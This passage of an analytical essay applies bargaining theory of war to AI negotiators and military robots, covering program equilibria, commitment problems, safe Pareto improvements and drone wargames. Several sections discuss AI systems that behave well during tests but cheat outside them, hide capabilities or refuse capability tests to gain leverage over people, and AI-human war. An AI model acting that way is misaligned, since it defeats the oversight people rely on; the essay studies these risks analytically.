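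At q = 0.7, for example, the two programs could give a low-cost B 36 and a high-cost B 16. In either case B gets 1 more than under A's gamble, and A can expect 78 instead of 74.5. A high-cost B would like to claim the 36, but A's program gives that much only if B proves its costs are low. A peaceful deal can therefore give B different amounts depending on its costs.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions. A program may stay silent but cannot present false information as true. Each program must bind the side that submits it, and the other side must be able to see that it does. Both sides need a source of random numbers they trust and a way to punish a cheat without revealing their own secrets to it. Even then, the theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. Two programs that use different definitions of a fair split could still reject each other's terms.

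Each program may also wait for the other to commit first. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each program simulates the other, but in a small fraction of cases it discloses and cooperates without checking, which stops the simulations from going on forever. A program that cheats can exploit this, but only slightly. If that fraction is 1 per cent and the most anyone can win is 100, their formula limits the gain from cheating to 100 × (1 ÷ 0.99² − 1), or about 2.

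### What inspecting a machine can show

DiGiovanni and Clifton present all this as an ideal, and wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the abilities it requires. One practical problem is that a machine's source code may contain the secrets the machine is supposed to protect. They suggest putting copies of the machines into a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code in full but report only the resulting decisions. If a copy tries to send out information that the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it.

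Schlegel and Sun have a similar idea, in which each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons, and the generals negotiate and then forget what they saw. A human general cannot forget on command, but an AI agent could if it ran inside a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a computer chip that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. However, such chips can leak information, and Schlegel and Sun cite attacks that time a chip's memory cache or watch which parts of memory it uses. Two states close to war would have strong reason to look for more leaks, and one of them might have made the chip.

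Reading a program also may not show what it will do. An inspector can at least look up the rules in a rule-based program. But a learned policy is often a neural network, which is largely made up of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can tell from these numbers how the system would respond to an ultimatum. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had worked together. Clifton adds that simulating a very complex system's behavior, which takes a lot of computing power, may be the only way to find out how willing it is to fight.

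Simulations have their own weakness, because a system that can recognise a test could cooperate during the test and cheat outside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton's design therefore hides from each program whether it is acting for real or inside another program's simulation.

A government could show inspectors one program, then change it afterwards or run a different one on another machine. A sealed chip can prove which program it is running, but not that the army follows that program's decisions. A government could also give its negotiating machine false figures about its army. Inspectors would then find a program designed to bargain honestly but working from the wrong numbers. Inspecting the software could therefore never fully replace inspecting the army itself.

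*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that making agents reveal their source code may be impractical, and that different developers' commitment systems may not work together. Experimental evidence is mixed so far. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a study of agents built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text or code. When these agents could read each other's programs, some cooperated and some deceived.

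### Disagreement between people and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that information failures are especially likely between people and AI. He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours.

Much of his argument is that the strength of such systems would be hard to estimate. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war. People and AIs have never fought a war, and they might fight over data and computer networks instead of land. Biological weapons may be useless against software. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and they make decisions far faster than people do.

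Goldstein recognises that difficulty in estimating the odds of victory does not cause war by itself. If both sides are equally unsure but both put one side's chance of victory at 60 per cent, the bargaining range does not shrink. The range disappears only if their estimates diverge, and he gives three reasons why they might. AIs and people may analyse the same data differently. People may be overconfident, because many assume that AI will always be docile and in effect put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent. Each side may also bluff, which could have a larger effect than usual when so little is known about what AI can do.

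Overconfidence on this scale would rule out a deal. If people are certain of winning a prize worth 100 and expect to lose 10 by fighting, they will insist on at least 90. An AI that gives itself a 40 per cent chance of winning and expects to lose 15 will want at least 25. The two demands add up to 115, which is more than the prize is worth.

By Fearon's definition, overconfidence and different methods of analysis are failures of rationality, not effects of private information. He suggests that such failures may cause more disagreements about military strength than private information does. If private information were often the cause, leaders who met unexpected resistance in a crisis should sometimes have concluded that they were less likely to win, but he knew of no clear case.

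People build AI systems and can test them before any conflict starts, which no state can do with a rival's army. This weakens Goldstein's argument if the tests are informative, but an AI that expected a conflict would have a reason to hide what it could do.

Goldstein recommends better measurement of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games that involve AI, and systems that analyse data more like people do. These steps should help people judge an AI's strength, but the AI would also need a reliable estimate of theirs. Better measurement could also recreate Country 2's problem, because a test that reveals an AI's strength may also reveal how to disable it. An AI that could refuse such a test would then have a reason to, even if passing it would have secured a better deal.

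## Why machines may be unable to trust a deal

Suppose A and B have inspected each other and agree on who would win a war, what each would lose in it, and how strong each will be in a few years. They may still fight, because a settlement that suits both today can depend on a promise that one of them will have no reason to keep later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

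A prize worth 100 is at stake in each of two periods, and a war now would decide who gets both. A would win that war with probability 0.7. But B is growing stronger, so A's chance will fall to 0.2 by the next period. War reduces A's payoff by 10 whenever it happens.

War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A. B can offer at most today's whole prize, 100. Next period, A could expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so B will concede only 10 then. Peace is therefore worth at most 110 to A, so A attacks.

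Both would do better than in a war if A got 140 of the 200 and B got 60. A would gain 10. B would also gain, because 60 is what it can expect to win by fighting before subtracting its losses. To carry out this deal, B would have to hand over 100 today and 40 next period. But next period B can offer 10 instead, and A will have to take it. A can predict this, so it has no reason to trust B's promise of 40.

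Raising the cost of war does little to prevent it. If war cost A 20, attacking now would be worth only 120, but A would have nothing to gain from fighting next period, so B would concede nothing then and peace would be worth 100. A would still attack unless war cost it at least 40. The speed of the change matters more. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B would have to concede 40 next period anyway, and it could easily offer enough today to keep A from attacking. Powell's 2006 paper is the standard account of how a shift in power can cause war between states that have no secrets from each other.

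### A race for advanced AI

The same reasoning applies if B is about to build an AI system far more capable than anything A has. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what would happen if the United States seemed likely to build such a system first. Its rivals might fear that it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an ability to get its way by every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could provide this, but the fear alone could be dangerous because a rival decides whether to attack based on what it believes.

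A has a much stronger incentive to attack if victory brings a lasting advantage. Suppose a prize of 100 is at stake in each of ten periods, and A expects to be powerless after the first. War now is worth 1,000 times A's chance of winning, minus 10 for losses from the fighting, while peace is worth at most 100. A would therefore attack even with a 12 per cent chance of victory. In a war between nuclear powers, the losses would be far greater than 10. If A's losses were 500, it would need a better than 60 per cent chance of victory to prefer war.

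B could try to prevent the attack by promising restraint. In the two-period example, A would hold off if it could count on getting 30 next period instead of 10. But B would gain 20 by breaking a promise to give A 30, so A can believe the promise only if breaking it would also cause B a loss of more than 20.

A country could give itself a reason to keep a deal by staking its reputation on it. The United States, for example, could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if their country benefited, and a country with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from foreign disapproval.

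Spending money up front to demonstrate good intentions would be even less convincing because, unlike mobilising an army, it would not deter a bluffer. A state that secretly plans to crush its rivals gains more from avoiding an early war than a peaceful state does, so it would be at least as willing to pay.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke the deal. With advanced AI, the United States might be able to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and its own adversary at once.

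The larger problem is the size of the deposit. If AI made next period's prize worth 10,000 instead of 100, war now would be worth 7,060 to A and peace at most 2,090. B would have to risk losing almost 5,000, nearly 50 times today's entire prize, to make its promise believable.

The United States could also try to make the attack impossible, for example with AI systems that refuse to help or weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a copy of a model can easily undo the training that makes it refuse. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no second, secret system. Even an AI that refused all military work might make scientific discoveries that led to new weapons.

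A rival that trusts the present government may still worry about its successor, or about how the present government would behave once nobody could stop it.

All these calculations treat the shift in power as certain. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy other countries. Suppose that in the two-period example A gives the shift a probability of s. If the shift does not happen, A expects to stay as strong as it is now, and B would concede 60 next period. Peace is then worth up to 100 + 10s + 60(1 − s) to A, which is more than the 130 it expects from war as long as s is below 0.6. If A thought each of the three conditions 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the probability of all three would be only about 51 per cent, and B could still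 offer enough to prevent war. A weak pledge might therefore be enough to keep the peace, even though it could never reassure a rival that was certain all three conditions would hold.

### Programs that read each other

People often solve commitment problems with contracts. The two shop owners who would both rather close on Sundays could sign an agreement that binds each of them only if the other signs. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives another example from retailing, the promise to match any competitor's price, which removes a rival's reason to cut prices. Courts enforce such promises, but no court can reliably enforce a treaty between powerful states. If machines could read each other's programs, they might not need a court to enforce their agreements.

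Suppose each side submits a program that reads the other program's source code, then chooses to cooperate (keep a treaty) or defect (launch a surprise attack). *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides would defect if they chose their moves directly instead of submitting programs.

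Suppose both sides submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both programs cooperate, and each side gets 3. If one side submits anything else, its rival's program will defect, so the most it can get is 1. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. He proved that in other games too, programs can sustain any outcome that the parties' actions can produce, provided each party gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to hurt it.

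Cooperating only with exact copies is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs would defect against each other even if they differed only in a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of these programs to warring cliques. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to decide beforehand which ones to include, and two hostile governments might find that as hard to negotiate as the treaty.

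### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. It looks for this proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also be used to prove statements about what programs do. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

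FairBot's behaviour against a copy of itself is less obvious. Each program will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, and it seems just as consistent for both to find no proof and defect. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb settles the matter. Roughly, if a system of axioms can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. The argument runs as follows:

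1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot's search will find it, and FairBot will cooperate. So if there is a proof of P, P is true.
3. Anyone can establish step 2 by reading FairBot's code, so the axioms can prove it too.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove P.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues show that the argument also works for two FairBots whose code differs, even if they are written in different programming languages, because it depends only on what the programs do.

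FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and offer PrudentBot, which must also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates. In a treaty between states, this correction looks less attractive because it amounts to attacking any state too trusting to retaliate.

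A real program cannot search for proofs for ever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length. One of these cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If it can check only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof it needs is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

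That program sounds more peaceful than FairBot, because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. But Löb's argument also applies to the statement P, "this program defects against its copy." If there is a proof of P, the program will find it and defect, so P is provable. With a long enough search, the two copies therefore defect against each other, whereas two copies of FairBot cooperate. Critch and colleagues argue that designers cannot yet rely on intuition to predict even a single meeting between programs like these, which is a strong reason not to put one in charge of an army.

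### Cooperation by simulation

It is also hard to prove things about the systems people now build. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Running the network is much easier, but two programs that run each other may never give an answer.

The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this in the same way as DiGiovanni and Clifton's disclosure programs. It cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would act against it and copies that action.

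Suppose A and B both submit this program. A's program draws a random number and, as a result, runs B's. The simulated copy of B's program draws its own number and runs A's. This third run draws a number in the 5 per cent range and cooperates. The simulated B copies that choice, and A's program copies the simulated B, so A cooperates. The chain may be longer or shorter, but it always ends in a run that cooperates, and every run above it does the same. Because each run has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, the chain contains 19 simulations on average.

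If B instead submits a program that always defects, A's program still cooperates 5 per cent of the time and gets nothing. The other 95 per cent of the time, it runs B's program, which defects, so A's program defects too. A's expected payoff is 0.95. B's is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, which is less than the 3 it would get by submitting the same program as A. Oesterheld compares A's program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

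A 5 per cent chance of being attacked while cooperating is small, but it would be far too high in a nuclear crisis. A designer could lower it to 0.1 per cent, but that would require 999 simulations on average instead of 19. This might be practical for a short program but not for a large neural network.

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot and the simulating program also cooperate with each other, so two governments could use different methods and still avoid war. The exact-copy program cooperates with neither FairBot nor the simulating program.

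Simulation is harder with a third country. If each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts almost two more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which simulating one randomly chosen opponent also fails. Country 1 sees Country 2 defect in the simulation but cannot tell whether Country 2 defected first or was punishing Country 3, so it does not know whom to punish. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets each program control how deep the simulations go. They also prove that, without a shared sequence, simulation cannot achieve everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

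These programs could solve the problem of the growing rival only if B were unable to replace its program. B could submit a program that pays A 40 next period, and A could read it and be satisfied, but by then B would be strong enough to switch the program off. The theory assumes that the program each side submits is the one that acts. Between states, somebody would have to guarantee this, which would again require escrow, with a third party holding B's machine as well as its money.

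### Merging two machines into one

Some people expect advanced AIs to avoid the problem by ceasing to be rivals. They could do this through a "value handshake", Clifton's name for building the joint successor that keeps their treaty. In the two-period example, the successor would control both sides' forces and use 140 of the 200 for A's purposes and 60 for B's. B could not cheat in the next period because it would no longer exist as a separate party.

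One of Clifton's doubts was that systems in a race might not have time to build the successor. In the example of the growing rival, if the successor takes a full period to build, A's chance of victory falls to 0.2 in the meantime, and B can then abandon the project and offer 10. The two sides would need to finish the merger before the balance of power shifted, and neither could hand over its weapons much earlier than the other.

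Both sides would also have to be sure that the successor had the agreed goals and would pass them on to any system it built later. Patell and Guest raise this difficulty about AI systems meant to respect sovereignty. Developers already struggle to control one system's behaviour, and controlling a long line of successors would presumably be harder. A method that made goals permanent would also preserve any mistakes in them.

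### When the ability to commit makes things worse

Even if A and B could trust each other's promises completely, they would still have to choose which deal to promise. In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, any split that gives A between 50 and 75 is better for both sides than war. Tennenholtz's theorem shows that programs can sustain every one of those splits, but it doesn't determine which one A and B will choose.

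Suppose each machine can either bind itself in advance to a tough demand or stay flexible. If both are flexible, A gets 62.5. A gets 72 if only A is tough and 53 if only B is. If both are tough, they go to war, which is worth 50 to A. A's gains over war in these four cases are 12.5, 22, 3 and 0, and B's payoffs are symmetric.

If A thinks there is an even chance that B will be tough, it can expect to gain 11 by being tough (0.5 × 22) and 7.75 by staying flexible (0.5 × 12.5 + 0.5 × 3). So A binds itself to the tough demand. If B makes the same calculation, it also binds itself, and war is certain. Each side will take this risk as long as it thinks the other is less than 76 per cent likely to be tough.

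Reading B's program would save A from this mistake only if B had already finished writing it. But a side that finishes first with a tough program can force the other to give way, so each has a reason to commit early, before it knows much about its rival. Greater credibility or openness therefore cannot remove the danger entirely.

Credible commitments also make threats more useful. Suppose A can do 30 units of harm to B, losing 10 itself, and demands 20 for not doing it. If A cannot bind itself to the threat, B can ignore it, because A would lose 10 and gain nothing by carrying it out. If A can bind itself, B would rather give up 20 than lose 30. But B may already have bound itself never to give in. If A puts the chance of this at 50 per cent, its expected gain from making the threat is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it goes ahead. In half of such cases A has to carry out the threat, and the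 two sides together lose 40 that they would have kept if neither had been able to commit.

Clifton similarly concludes that perfect commitment and disclosure might prevent many wars, but that a small improvement in them could encourage more threats and leave everyone worse off.

### Making a clash less harmful

A more modest aim is to limit the damage when demands clash. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggested another round of bargaining as a fallback. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that "renegotiate". If their original choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, they move to one at least as good for both.

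Renegotiation can also encourage tougher demands. Suppose A and B agree that, if both are tough, an arbitrator will leave each with 10 more than it would get from war. Toughness is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so both will always be tough and gain 10, less than the 12.5 they would have gained if both were flexible. This is still much better than war, but a side that expected a flexible rival gains less than it expected.

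Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements to avoid such losses. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true no matter how the parties would have behaved without the change, so they can accept it without first agreeing on who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other. In their version, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose this on its own, because swerving is always better for it. But conceding gives the two drivers a total of 8, compared with 6 when either or both swerve.

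Before playing, the drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and then act according to this table. The first number in each pair is the first driver's payoff.

| First driver writes | Second driver writes | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
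| Dare | Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| Swerve | Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which leaves the strategic position unchanged. Both games, for example, have an equilibrium in which each driver dares one time in six. If the drivers write on paper what they would have done on the road, neither can lose from the agreement in any row, and they crash less often.

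The agreement keeps some risk of a crash by design, because without it the drivers would lose nothing by daring and would both always write "dare". The guarantee also depends on the drivers playing the two games in the same way. This assumption is reasonable for machines that maximise expected value, but a human leader might well dare more readily when a clash means losing 2 instead of 9.

This method needs a source of extra value, which the territorial dispute lacks because every peaceful split already uses the whole 100. A and B therefore cannot improve all the peaceful outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. A and B would agree that if both are tough, they will not fight, but each will keep only what war would have been worth to it, 50 for A and 25 for B. The remaining 25 would go to the outsider, who bought the right to it beforehand. If the outsider thought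 there was a 10 per cent chance that both would be tough, the right would be worth 2.5, and A and B could share the price.

Nobody would fight under this scheme, and a tough demand would be no more attractive than before. But the buyer must have no influence on the negotiation, neither side may commit to a demand before the sale, and A and B must not learn the price until they have finished. A and B must also be able to bind themselves to pay, and states that can meet all these conditions have already solved much of their commitment problem.

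Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested related schemes on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Safe improvements existed substantially more often when payments were allowed. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because the players could fight over who gets the gains. A and B could agree that some safe improvement would help and still disagree about which one to adopt.

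### Giving a threat a harmless target

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) traces the proposal to Baumann in 2017. A machine's designers make it care about preventing some additional, harmless event as much as about preventing a real harm. Clifton's example of a harmless event is simulating clouds.

Suppose B's designers build it to treat a simulation of clouds as a loss of 30. A can now demand 20 by threatening to simulate clouds, and B gives in or refuses exactly as it would if A had threatened real harm. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A still loses 10, but B's principal loses nothing. A is no worse off than before, so it has no reason to object, whereas it might object strongly if B committed never to give in.

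A has to believe that B really cares about the clouds, or it will keep threatening real harm. Running the simulation also has to reduce A's payoff by about as much as carrying out the harm would. If it reduced A's payoff by only 1, A would make threats it would once have considered too risky, and B would give in more often. Surrogate goals also would not help B against a preventive attack, because A would be fighting to win the prize while it still could, and threatening to simulate clouds would not win it.

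## Whose aims the robots serve, and what cheaper war does

A machine that can prove its strength and keep its promises still works for a principal, who may want conquest. In the dispute over a territory worth 100, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. If A built an army that raised this to 95 per cent, B could expect 5 − 15 = −10 from fighting, so A's machine would demand the whole territory and B would give it up. There would be no war, but this is hardly the outcome people hope for when they imagine robots that negotiate.

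Some principals would reject any settlement the other side would offer. If A's ruler valued the glory of victory as much as half the territory, war at the original odds would be worth 0.6 × 150 − 10 = 80 to him, and B would never concede more than 75. A machine that served him faithfully would advise him to attack.

Whether Arkin's robots would follow the laws of war also depends on who owns them. In *Robots in war*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016) doubts that armies will always keep the "humanitarian setting" at 100 per cent. In his view, supporters of such robots contradict themselves by claiming both that well-trained soldiers from civilised countries break the rules so often that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists respect the rules so much that they would never program a robot to break them. Russell writes in *What if* that even if ethically adequate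 robots existed, there would be "no guarantee they would be used ethically".

This does not refute the modest claim that a government that wants to obey the law could do it better with robots, but it does undermine the idea that such robots would make war in general more humane. Russell adds that robots would not be used only when and where soldiers are used now. A million rifles are useless without a million people to carry them and something like a whole state to support those people, but a handful of people who could never have raised an army might be able to buy and program a million autonomous weapons.

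### A program that never fights

A designer might respond by building a machine that never fights, even if its principal wants it to. Suppose A and B each choose between such a machine and one that fights if it cannot get an acceptable deal. Two machines that never fight split the territory evenly, since neither can threaten the other. Two machines that can fight agree to give A 62.5 in four disputes out of five and go to war in the other. If only one can fight, it demands everything and gets it. The table shows the average payoffs, with A's first.

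| | B's machine never fights | B's machine fights if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A's machine never fights | 50, 50 | 0, 100 |
| A's machine fights if necessary | 100, 0 | 60, 35 |

Whatever B chooses, A does better with the machine that will fight, and the same is true for B. So both choose it, and occasional wars reduce their combined payoff by 5 on average. B would sign a treaty that allowed only machines that never fight, because it would then get 50 instead of 35. A would refuse, because it would lose the 10 it gains from being stronger. A program that renounces fighting only if its rival's program does the same would protect B from exploitation, but it would not give A a reason to renounce fighting.

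Russell sees a similar weakness in British policy. In the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he notes that Britain has renounced autonomous weapons but opposes a binding treaty against them. He argues that if such weapons could decide a war, this policy is "military suicide", because Britain's enemies remain free to build them. He also thinks Britain defines "autonomous" so narrowly that it has given up very little.

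One-sided restraint can work. Russell points out that the United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969 because a race to develop them would have given many other countries the means to threaten it. That decision helped bring about an international ban. But the United States kept its other weapons, so no rival could treat it like a machine that never fights.

A ban on autonomous weapons would also have to remain effective if someone updated a weapon's software after the inspectors had left. Russell suggests that a treaty should require a physical gap between a piloted drone's computer and its firing circuit, so that new software alone could not make it autonomous.

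### Cheaper war leaves less room for a deal

Robots may also change the losses from war. With losses of 10 for A and 15 for B, both sides prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 75 to war. If robots cut these losses to 2 and 5, A will insist on at least 58 and B will concede at most 65, so the bargaining range shrinks from 25 points to 7.

A small misjudgement is then enough to cause a war. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 60 per cent, but A puts it at 65 and B puts it at 55. At the old costs, A would insist on at least 55 and B would concede up to 70, so they could settle anywhere in between. At the new costs, A insists on at least 63 and B will concede no more than 60, so no settlement is acceptable to both.

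A side that expects to lose less in a war is also more tempted to gamble. In the earlier example of hidden costs, A made the safe offer of 35 and kept 65 when there was only a 30 per cent chance that B's costs were high. If robots cut A's own losses from 10 to 2, the risky offer of 15 becomes worth 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 58 = 66.1 to A. A therefore switches to the risky offer, and the probability of war rises from zero to 70 per cent.

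Total destruction can fall even if wars become more common. If the two sides together lose 7 in a war instead of 25, their total losses fall unless war becomes more than about three and a half times as likely.

However, robots might not make war less deadly for soldiers. Russell uses the term "sole ownership fallacy" for the assumption that only one's own side will have them. Robots keep soldiers out of danger only if the enemy has no robots. In Ukraine, human-piloted drones drop grenades into trenches and help artillery find its targets, and Russell told the Lords that these drones were probably raising casualties among soldiers.

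Robots can also reduce one side's losses in war while increasing the other's. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes armed forces trying to use cheap drones with fairly simple AI to destroy tanks, air defences and even aircraft carriers that cost far more. If A's drones cut its own losses to 2 but raised B's to 30, the range would run from 58 to 90. This wider range might make war less likely, but a split halfway along it would give A 74 instead of 62.5.

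### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Deaths discourage governments from starting wars, but they also create pressure for revenge. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this difference with 28 people who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to seven teams, each playing the staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a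 response plan.

| What the teams did | Teams that lost a drone (of 4) | Teams that lost a crew (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a military operation to recover wreckage or bodies | 1 (only "if easy") | 2 |
| Worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation | 3 | 2 |
| Expressed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone still worried about looking weak, but they sought milder ways to show resolve, such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force nearby. They also joked about the loss, with one officer asking where to bury the survivors. By contrast, an Army colonel on a team that lost a crew said that the gloves were off.

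Seven teams is a very small sample, but if the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes anyway, all three would land in the crewed group by chance only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued, so the difference does not depend entirely on deaths.

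The games had no live opponent to strike back, and the players were Americans with military backgrounds, not elected leaders. The games also covered only one loss, and Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a rival keeps shooting down drones. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft.

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) concludes that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate. Lin-Greenberg explicitly denies that drones prevent war, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025). Restraint after the loss of an aircraft can still give diplomats more time. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down and captured the American pilot Gary Powers, and the two countries' leaders cancelled a summit. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would probably have gone ahead if the aircraft had been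 a drone.

That extra time depends on people deciding how to respond. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments promote war between drones as a way to save lives, and gradually hand control to AI. Automatic defences then answer each border violation with a bigger one, until the fighting kills almost everyone. The scenario shows why results from remotely piloted drones may not carry over to robots that retaliate by themselves, though it is not evidence that such a war is likely. Lin-Greenberg treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

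### Why a war without casualties may not settle anything

In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) expects war between machines to be more frequent but less decisive. He argues that fighting helps settle disputes partly because it hurts. A country that keeps fighting while its soldiers die shows that it cares about the prize. One that loses only machines gives much weaker evidence of this, so its enemy may suspect that it would give up once people started dying.

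An enemy facing robots has a reason to kill people instead. Destroying a robot achieves little if its owner can easily replace it, and if there are no soldiers on the battlefield, the people within reach are mostly civilians. Gartzke mentions the Somali warlord Aidid, who persuaded President Clinton to withdraw American forces by inflicting 18 casualties. Gartzke expects a weaker side facing robots to turn to bombings and terrorism, or to give in if it is unwilling to attack civilians. Robots could therefore bring peace in some places but lead to far more attacks on civilians in others.

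The side with better technology may also end up killing civilians. Britain and the United States entered the Second World War hoping that bombers would spare them the slaughter of the trenches. When precise bombing proved impractical, they bombed cities.

Cheap robots could also revive conquest. Gartzke suggests that European empires declined partly because occupying a country took so many people, and robots could patrol it for much less. In the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus warns of wars over resources in places people can hardly reach, such as the poles and the deep oceans. Robots could also change who the principals are, because a ruler who can suppress protests with machines needs the public's loyalty less and has less reason to let it vote.

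Gartzke had no war without human soldiers to study, so he relies on theory and historical parallels. The experimental evidence on resolve is mixed. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports three studies, with British members of parliament among the participants, on threats to use nuclear weapons through an automated launch system. The results were somewhat inconsistent, but each study found at least some evidence that automation could help a state coerce its rivals. Automation may make the outcome less certain, so that backing down looks safer to the rival. This is compatible with Gartzke's argument because, unlike a replaceable drone, a machine that might start a nuclear war also puts its owner's people at risk.

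### Could robots fight instead of people?

Tesla imagined machines fighting while the nations watched. Gartzke discusses a stranger version from a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, in which two planets fight a war entirely by computer simulation, but the citizens whom the computer counts as dead must walk into disintegration booths.

Gartzke finds this arrangement implausible, since each planet would gain by hiding its citizens or hacking the simulation. The two sides would also have to agree on how to simulate a war, and they might fight over that. If they did agree, they would already know roughly who would win and could settle without the simulation.

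A battle between real robots avoids that problem because nobody has to agree on a model beforehand. But the loser still has to accept the result. Suppose A's robots destroy B's, and A claims the whole territory, worth 100. If B's people could fight on with a 30 per cent chance of victory and losses of 15, fighting would be worth 30 − 15 = 15 to B, so it would reject any settlement that gave it less. If the territory were worth only 40, fighting on would be worth 12 − 15 = −3, and B would accept defeat. Gartzke similarly thinks that robot combat could settle disputes only over very limited aims. Even then, a lottery would be cheaper if both sides agreed on the odds.

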